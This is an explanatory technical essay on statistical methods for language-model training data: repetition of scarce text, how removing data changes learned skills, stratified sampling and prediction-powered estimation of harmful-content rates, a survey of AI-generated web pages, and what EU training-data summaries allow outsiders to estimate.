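Suppose legal text makes up 1% of a corpus, and an analyst wants it to count for 10%. A random sample of 1,000 documents will contain about ten legal ones, and the legal part of the estimate will depend on them alone. Each legal document gets a weight of 10%/1% = 10, and each of the others gets 90%/99% = 0.91. The squared coefficient of variation of these weights is 0.82, so if the weights are unrelated to the property measured, the sample is only as precise as 1,000/1.82 ≈ 550 equally weighted documents.

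A builder who wants a model to see more legal text usually has to repeat it. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, give the number of repetitions as

r = h × D_total / D_target

where h is the share of training given to the scarce text, D_total is the number of training tokens, and D_target is the number of different tokens of scarce text. If a run uses a trillion tokens and the builder has 10 billion tokens of legal text, a 10% share requires 0.10 × 1,000/10 = 10 passes. Both the analyst and the builder count the same legal text ten times, without adding any new legal text.

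For the analyst, the cost is a noisier estimate. For the builder, each further pass teaches the model less, and eventually the model overfits, which means that it memorizes the repeated text and gets worse at predicting new text of the same kind. Sedova and colleagues estimate the value of repeated text as

effective tokens = D_target × (1 + R × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R)))

where R is a constant fitted to training runs. If R were 10, ten passes over the legal text would be worth about 6.9 passes over new text, and no number of passes would be worth more than 11.

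#### How much repetition a model tolerates

Sedova and colleagues report a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that repeating a whole dataset about four times does almost no harm. In their own experiments, Sedova and colleagues repeated only the scarce part of a mixture and kept the rest fresh. Over more than 2,000 runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters, the best number of repetitions reached 15 to 20. They suggest that the fresh text delays overfitting.

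Li and colleagues found that the best number of repetitions was lower for mixtures, at about five for mathematics and fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text. Sedova and colleagues found that larger models do best with fewer repetitions, while Li and colleagues found that larger models can benefit from slightly more. Li and colleagues attribute this kind of disagreement to the length of training. A larger model overfits sooner if it trains on the same number of tokens, but in their experiments the number of tokens grew in proportion to model size.

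Builders often limit repetition. According to *LinMix* (2026), a method called Olmix allows at most four passes. In the legal example, that would hold legal text to 4% of the mixture instead of 10%. Survey statisticians similarly trim very large weights. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that trimming makes estimates more stable but introduces a small bias.

Another option is to accept more documents. Sedova and colleagues compared repeating the top 1% of a corpus, ranked by quality score, with training on a broader selection from the top 10%. After 30 billion tokens of training, the broader selection gave a prediction loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1% (lower is better). *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that giving high-quality text too much weight can make a model worse when that text is scarce.

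Two runs with identical shares can still differ because of repetition. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that small trial runs and full training runs repeat scarce text different numbers of times. A one-billion-token trial run with a 10% legal share would use 100 million legal tokens without repeating any document. The full run would have the same share but repeat every legal document ten times. A builder who tests the mixture only in the small run could miss the overfitting this repetition causes.

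Weights matter in testing a model as well as in training it, because an unweighted test can miss differences between models. Oh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict diabetes, one with survey weights and one without, using a US health survey that deliberately includes extra older people. On the unweighted sample, both had a 78.2% chance of ranking a random person with diabetes above a random person without it. When they weighted the test results to represent the US population, the figures were 83.0% with weighted training and 80.9% without, although the margins of error overlap.

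### What happens when builders remove part of the data

Model developers sometimes remove text from training data to stop a model from learning a skill that people could misuse, so they need to know how the model's behavior changes when, say, 90% of the relevant text is gone.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied this with harmless skills. In one experiment, they trained models on chess games and measured how well the models responded when the king was in check. The replies to check stayed in the text, but only a fraction f of them counted when training the model to predict the next move. Marosi and Antal then compared models that were equally good at predicting the rest of the text. The odds of a legal reply, meaning its probability divided by the probability of a reply that leaves the king in check, followed a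 simple rule:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) is the odds for a model trained on all the replies to check, and odds(0) is for a model trained on none of them. The second model still does fairly well because it can learn much of the skill from the rest of the games.

Suppose the model with full training gives a legal reply 90% of the time and the model without it 50% of the time. Their odds are 9 and 1, and the rule gives the following probabilities.

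| Share of examples kept | Odds of a legal reply | Probability of a legal reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 5 | 83% |
| 20% | 2.6 | 72% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 0% | 1 | 50% |

The drop in probability is far from proportional to the number of examples removed. Removing half of the examples lowers the probability by only 7 points, while removing the last tenth lowers it by 14. If a builder estimates that a filter leaves 10% of the examples when it really leaves 20%, this twofold error makes the prediction of the model's behavior wrong by 8 points.

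The rule also worked for models with 7 billion parameters when 30% of the training targets naming a country's capital were kept. Its predictions of the odds were typically within about 15%, while assuming the odds were proportional to the share kept would have given errors of about 84%. For several skills in other areas, such as the board game Othello, the rule was much less accurate unless Marosi and Antal fitted it to each skill.

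Removing examples had a larger effect on better models. Early in chess training, models trained on none of the examples had about 13% of the odds of models trained on all of them, but this fell to about 1.4% as both improved. When the rest of the data contributes so little, the odds become nearly proportional to the share of examples kept. A rare behavior's odds are almost equal to its probability, so under this rule its frequency would also be nearly proportional to that share.

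A model can also learn a missing skill quickly. When Marosi and Antal put the replies to check back into training, the models needed less than 1% of the tokens a new model would need to learn them, or up to 7.5% counting the steps needed to restart training. They describe a similar result by Rathi and Radford, who removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The removal affected larger models more, but further training on less than 0.2% of the number of pretraining tokens undid the effect. Therefore, even an accurate estimate that a corpus contains almost no text on a subject doesn't show that a model trained on it would be slow to learn that subject.

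These experiments don't show how the rate of hateful or abusive text in a corpus affects a model's language. A model may pick up abusive language as a stylistic habit, which could depend on the data differently than a skill such as escaping check does. To measure that effect, a builder could train small models on corpora with different known rates of abusive text, keep everything else as similar as possible, and count how often each model produces abuse.

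## What sampling plan would support a claim about a whole corpus?

Suppose a builder wants to estimate what fraction of the 100 million documents in a finished corpus are harmful. Every document is on disk, so random sampling is possible. A few thousand human labels can then give a usable estimate, but how usable it is depends a lot on which documents people label.

### From a claim to a list of documents

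The builder first has to choose the target population and the unit. "All documents in the final corpus, counting repeats" and "all distinct texts in the final corpus" will have different shares of harmful pages if harmful pages have more copies than other pages. The builder also has to write down the definition of harm before labeling starts, with a rule for awkward cases such as news reports that quote hate speech.

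The sampling frame can be a table with one row per document, giving its site, language, length, number of copies and classifier score. The number of rows should equal the number of documents used in training. For a claim about distinct texts, the builder can sample by content hash or weight each document by one over its number of copies. If the claim is about the crawl before filtering, the table also needs the rejected pages, or a random sample of them with suitable weights.

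The next step is to choose strata, and languages are a sensible choice if the builder wants a separate rate for each one. For the overall rate, strata should differ as much as possible in how harmful their documents are. Grouping documents by a harm classifier's score usually achieves this better than grouping them by language or topic.

Within each stratum, the builder picks documents with a random number generator and records each one's chance of selection. Labelers shouldn't see the classifier's score, which could sway them. If a garbled document is drawn, it has to stay in the sample, with a separate label for garbled text. Replacing it with the next suitable document would repeat the mistake in the press sections of the Brown Corpus.

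### How many documents to label in each stratum

The stratified estimate is Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ, where p̂ₕ is the harmful rate among the labeled documents in stratum h. Its variance is

variance = Σ Wₕ² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × Sₕ² / nₕ

In stratum h, nₕ is the number of labeled documents, Nₕ is the total number of documents, and Sₕ is the standard deviation of the property. For a yes-or-no property with rate pₕ, Sₕ² is about pₕ(1 − pₕ). The factor in brackets is close to 1 unless people label a large part of the stratum.

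Differences between strata don't appear in this variance, because the builder knows the shares Wₕ exactly. The shares in the sample also don't have to equal the shares in the corpus, since each stratum's rate gets its correct weight afterwards. That leaves the builder free to choose the nₕ. Neyman's 1934 paper gives the choice that minimizes the variance for a total of n labels:

nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / Σ WₖSₖ

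where the sum runs over all strata. A stratum gets more labels if it is large or if its documents vary a lot.

Suppose the builder divides the corpus into three bands of classifier score and can afford 2,000 labels. The true harmful rate is 0.5%.

| Classifier score | Share of corpus | Harmful rate | Sₕ | Labels in proportion to share | Labels by Neyman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.032 | 1,800 | 1,352 |
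| 0.1 to 0.5 | 9% | 1% | 0.099 | 180 | 426 |
| Above 0.5 | 1% | 32% | 0.466 | 20 | 222 |

A simple random sample of 2,000 documents has a standard error of 0.158 percentage points. Matching the sample to the corpus shares lowers it only to 0.141. Neyman's rule lowers it to 0.094, and a simple random sample would need about 5,600 labeled documents to do the same. The sample drawn under Neyman's rule has eleven times as many documents from the top band as the corpus shares would give it. About 3.8% of the sampled documents are therefore harmful, but weighting the bands by their corpus shares brings the estimate back to 0.5%.

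The rule needs Sₕ, which nobody knows before labeling. A builder can estimate it from a pilot sample. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, instead guess it from the classifier's confidence in each answer. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every band gets some labels. If the builder trusted the classifier and labeled nothing below 0.1, the estimate would miss the 18% of harmful documents in that band and settle at 0.41%, however many labels the other bands received.

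The lowest band is also the main source of uncertainty. Its 1,352 labeled documents will include between one and two harmful ones on average, and each one adds 0.067 points to the overall estimate. About one time in four, the sample will include none, and the usual formula will then treat the band's rate as exactly zero. By the rule of three, the band's rate could still be as high as 0.22%, which would add 0.2 points to the overall rate, so the builder should report that limit as well.

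### Drawing sites before pages

The builder may prefer to draw sites first and then pages within them, perhaps because fetching pages from thousands of sites is slow. Each page's chance of selection is then the site's chance times the page's chance within the site. Suppose a stratum has 10,000 sites, and the builder draws 100. One of these sites has 500 pages, and the builder labels five. Each of those five pages had a 1/100 × 1/100 chance of selection, so each gets a weight of 10,000. The builder again has to calculate the margin of error by resampling whole sites, this time within each stratum.

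### Combining human labels with predictions for every document

A classifier can score all 100 million documents, while people read only 2,000. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two as

estimate = average prediction over all documents + average of (label − prediction) over the labeled documents

The second term measures the classifier's average error and removes it. If the labeled documents are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the classifier is.

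*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that this formula is identical to the difference estimator that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976. Survey statisticians call the method model-assisted estimation, because the predictions make an estimate more precise but its validity comes from the random draw. When documents have unequal chances of selection, each difference between label and prediction is weighted by one over the document's chance of selection, as *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) sets out.

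When a property is rare, the simple version can be less precise than using the human labels alone. Take the earlier classifier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, which flags 1.4% of documents when 0.5% are harmful. Among 2,000 random documents, people will find about 10 harmful ones, 2 of which the classifier missed, and about 20 harmless ones that it flagged. The average correction is (2 − 20)/2,000 = −0.9%, and 1.4% − 0.9% gives the right answer of 0.5%. But the false alarms make the correction noisy, so the standard error is 0.233 percentage points, compared with 0.158 for the human labels alone.

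*PPI++* (2023), the source of the method already described for adjusting a human count, avoids this with a tuning weight λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (average prediction over all documents − average prediction over the labeled documents)

The best λ is approximately the slope from regressing the labels on the predictions, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictions. Here it is 0.29, because 29% of flagged documents are harmful and almost none of the others are. With this λ, the standard error falls to 0.139 points, which is still a small gain for scoring 100 million documents. A classifier that reports a well-calibrated probability would be more useful than one that only flags or passes documents.

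The builder may not need to score the whole corpus, because scoring a random million documents and labeling 2,000 of them adds almost nothing to the standard error. Mozer points out that survey statisticians call this a two-phase design and have variance formulas for it. The scored documents do have to be a random sample of the target population. If the builder scores whatever documents are at hand, the estimate describes only that collection, even with human labels.

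#### Predictions within strata

Strata help most when the classifier makes the same kind of error on the documents within each one. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts star ratings from 1 to 5 but avoids extremes, guessing about one star too low for good items and one star too high for bad ones. A single correction averages the two errors and leaves a lot of variation. If the researcher splits the items at a predicted rating of 2.5, the error is nearly constant within each part, so a few labels are enough to correct it.

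Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, tested this on 25,996 school essays that people had already graded. They had ChatGPT grade every essay too, divided the essays into eight strata by ChatGPT's grade and essay length, and simulated having human grades for only 30% of them. ChatGPT's grades were too high on average in every stratum, by amounts ranging from 0.55 points for long essays it graded low to 3.38 points for short essays it graded high. The table gives the variance of the estimated average grade as a multiple of the variance with human grades for every essay.

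| Method | Variance relative to full human grading |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 3.31 |
| Human grades and predictions, simple random sample | 2.55 |
| The same, stratified in proportion to size | 1.93 |
| The same, stratified by Neyman's rule | 1.88 |

These figures come from one draw. Over 20 draws, stratifying lowered the variance by about 21%. Neyman's rule, which here uses the spread of the prediction errors in place of Sₕ, lowered it little further, even though Mozer and colleagues used the true spreads. They recommend sampling in proportion to stratum size by default.

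That advice suits essay grades better than rare harms. The largest spread in the essay strata was about 1.6 times the smallest. In the harm example, the largest is about 15 times the smallest, which is why Neyman's rule did much better there. The choice of bands matters too. Fisch and colleagues used ten equally large bands of predicted score, and on one dataset of machine-written summaries, their method was as precise with 300 human ratings as 600 ratings alone would have been. But in the harm example, ten equal bands would mix the worst 1% of documents with the next 9%, which would raise the standard error from 0.094 to 0.108 points.

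The gains from strata and predictions also overlap. If the classifier gives every document in a band the same prediction, the predictions cancel out of the formula, leaving only the human labels and the shares. If a builder has already stratified by score, adding predictions helps only if they separate documents within a band.

As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, a single correction for the whole corpus can fail for comparisons between its parts, such as German and English text. Mozer shows that the estimated difference between two groups is then off by the difference between the classifier's average errors in those groups, and labeling more documents doesn't reduce this bias.

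### A survey of AI-generated web text

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, by Visokay, Pan and colleagues, carries out nearly all of this plan on the web. It uses 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026 to estimate what fraction of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited.

The target population is the pages in each Common Crawl archive from which software could extract at least 500 characters of main text. These pages make up 58% of all captures. The sampling frame is the crawl's index, joined to a graph of links between domains.

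For each crawl, Visokay and colleagues ranked the domains by PageRank and divided them into six strata. The most central stratum is the top 0.001% of domains, about 900 of them, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The least central stratum holds 90% of domains, including the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a pizza restaurant. They took every domain in the top stratum and a random sample from each of the others, aiming for 20,000 domains per crawl. They then sampled pages at random within each domain. The complete sample has 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains.

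Their allocation is a compromise between estimating each stratum well and estimating the whole crawl well, so it gives the central strata far more than their share of domains. A simple random sample of pages would have contained few from the most central domains.

#### Detector errors in each kind of page

Readers can't reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a page, so the study used two automatic detectors instead of labeling pages by hand. Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored those with English text.

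To measure Open Pangram's false positives, Visokay and colleagues used the 30 crawls from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web, so they treated almost any flag as a mistake. They had set the detector's threshold to flag 1% of human text in a test set, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the old bilingual ones. As a check, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

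About a quarter of the pages in the target population are bilingual. Even if people had written all of them, Open Pangram would wrongly flag enough as AI text to make up about 7% of the whole crawl. Using the wrong error rate would also distort the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose the detector flags 40% of bilingual pages and detects 72% of AI text. The corrected estimate of the AI share of these pages is 26% with the bilingual false-positive rate, but 53% with the English-only rate.

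The false-positive rate also varied with page length, centrality and domain ending (.com, .gov and so on), so the study divides pages into nearly 400 cells by these three traits and language. A statistical model estimates the prevalence in each cell, using information from similar cells much as the Xbox election forecast did. The model lets the false-positive rate differ between cells but uses only two sensitivities, one for English and one for all other languages, because there is too little labeled AI text to estimate more. Post-stratification then weights each cell by its number of pages in the crawl.

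#### Results, and why old rates expire

The estimate for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 22.9% to 24.4%. Prevalence ranges from 11.6% in the most central stratum to 27.5% in the least central. It is 32.8% on English-only pages and 17.0% on pages with no English. On .com sites it is 29.5%, compared with 5.8% on .gov sites.

The overall figure rose by 21.7 points between December 2021 and August 2026. To see how much of this came from changes in the mix of pages, Visokay and colleagues split each stratum's contribution using a formula that Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955:

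change in contribution = average share × change in rate + average rate × change in share

where each average is over the two dates. The two least central strata contributed 17.1 points. Of these, 15.7 came from rising rates within the strata, and only 1.4 from the strata's growing share of pages.

A researcher with a perfect sample from December 2021 would have found that the prevalence of AI text was about 2%. Reweighting that sample to the 2026 shares of the six strata would barely change the estimate, because AI text was rare in every stratum in 2021. To get a valid estimate for 2026, the researcher would need to sample and measure new pages.

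#### Two assumptions and several limits

One of the study's two stated assumptions for post-stratification is that the number of pages in each cell is known. That number is an exact count for the three most central strata and an estimate from a separate counting sample for the others.

The other assumption is that the sampled pages in a cell represent the cell's unsampled pages. Random draws make this much more plausible than a convenience sample would, but they don't guarantee it here. The study draws a limited number of pages from each domain, so a page on a huge site is less likely to be selected than a page on a small site in the same stratum. The model treats all pages in a cell as interchangeable instead of weighting them to correct for these unequal chances. If large and small sites in a cell use AI to different extents, the cell's estimate is biased.

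The intervals are also probably somewhat too narrow, because they don't fully account for the clustering of pages by site. A model with a separate effect for each of half a million domains was too slow to fit, so the study treats pages on the same site as independent once their cell is accounted for.

A more serious uncertainty is how well the detectors work on recent text. A rise in flags after 2021 could mean more AI text or more false alarms, and the crawls alone can't show which. The main model assumes that each detector's accuracy changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Variations on this model gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2% for August 2026. Assuming no change in accuracy gave 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift freely, the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%. The narrow interval around 23.6%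 holds only if the assumption of a single change is about right.

The estimate covers only what Common Crawl reached. It leaves out pages behind logins, text inside apps, sites that block the crawler (including many of the large social networks), and short posts and reviews that have their own page.

### When random sampling is impossible

If a researcher has only a convenience sample, or the pages of interest no longer exist, she can use a sensitivity analysis to work out how much the estimate would change under different assumptions about how the pages were selected.

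If harmful pages in a stratum are r times as likely as harmless ones to enter the sample, and the sample shows a harmful rate of m, rearranging the earlier formula for the measured rate gives a true rate of

p = m / (m + r(1 − m))

The researcher's quota sample of news, forum and shop pages showed harmful rates of 1%, 4% and 0.5%, or 2.1% overall. If she believes that harmful pages were between half as likely and equally likely to enter the sample as harmless pages, the true rates could be as high as 2.0%, 7.7% and 1.0%. Her overall estimate becomes a range from 2.1% to 4.1%, which contains the true rate of 2.9%. If she can't rule out that harmful pages were twice as likely to enter, the lower end of the range falls to 1.1%.

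The range is only as reliable as the limits on r, so those limits need some evidence. For example, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 97% of misinformation sites and 52% of reputable news sites were open to Common Crawl in May 2025. For a claim about news sites, this suggests an r of about 1.9 from blocking alone.

If some pages had no chance of inclusion, r does not help, but the size of the missing part still limits the error. Suppose a filter deleted 10% of a crawl and 1% of the remaining pages are harmful. The harmful rate in the whole crawl is then between 0.9%, if none of the deleted pages were harmful, and 10.9%, if all of them were. That range is too wide to be useful, so it is more informative to work out how many of the deleted pages would have to be harmful for a claim to fail. A claim that less than 2% of the crawl is harmful holds if fewer than 11% of the deleted pages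 were harmful, and someone who knows the filter may be able to judge whether that is likely.

#### Checking against a small random sample

Often a company can afford only a small random sample. Suppose it already has 100,000 labeled pages from user complaints and old projects, 1.0% of them harmful. It then draws 2,000 pages at random from the corpus and finds that 36 (1.8%) are harmful. The random sample has a standard error of 0.3 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 0.8 points. The company should report the 1.8% with its margin of error and set aside the 1.0%, even though the 1.0% looks more precise.

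Agreement between the samples would be weaker evidence. With 2,000 random pages and a true rate of 1%, the margin of error is about 0.44 percentage points, so the convenience sample could be wrong by nearly half the true rate without the test showing it.

The company can still use the 100,000 old labels to train a classifier, score the whole corpus with it and use the random sample to correct the predictions. The classifier may reproduce the biases of the old labels, but the correction removes their effect on the overall estimate. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) proposes the same approach for opinion surveys and points to versions for weighted, stratified and clustered samples.

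### What outsiders can estimate from a list of sources

Outsiders usually can't sample a commercial training corpus. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers use the template to report the kinds of sources they used, such as public datasets, licensed collections, scraped pages, user data and synthetic data. They also have to name the large public datasets and list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer.

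Such a list lets a newspaper check whether its site was a major source. It also lets a researcher download a named public dataset and estimate its rate of harmful content with the plan above. But that rate applies to the dataset as published. The provider may have filtered the dataset, repeated parts of it or used only a fraction, and the summary doesn't give each document's chance of ending up in training.

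The domain list is an incomplete frame. The survey of AI text gives a rough idea of the error that leaving out small sites can cause, although it ranks domains by centrality, not by amount of content. The least central 90% of domains hold about two-fifths of the pages, and 27.5% of their pages contain AI text, so the rate for the most central 10% must be about 21%. Even a perfect random sample of pages from those most central domains would understate the overall rate of 23.6% by two to three points. The error could be much larger for a property such as spam, if it is concentrated on small sites.

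A list of sources also doesn't give the numbers needed to compute μ = Σ Wₕ μₕ, which are each source's share of the documents (Wₕ) and its harmful rate after filtering (μₕ). A provider could supply this information by publishing, for each stratum, the number of documents and tokens, the distribution of classifier scores and the fraction its filters removed, along with human labels for a stratified random sample. If it can't release the text, it could let an outside auditor draw the sample and publish only the labels and each document's chance of selection.
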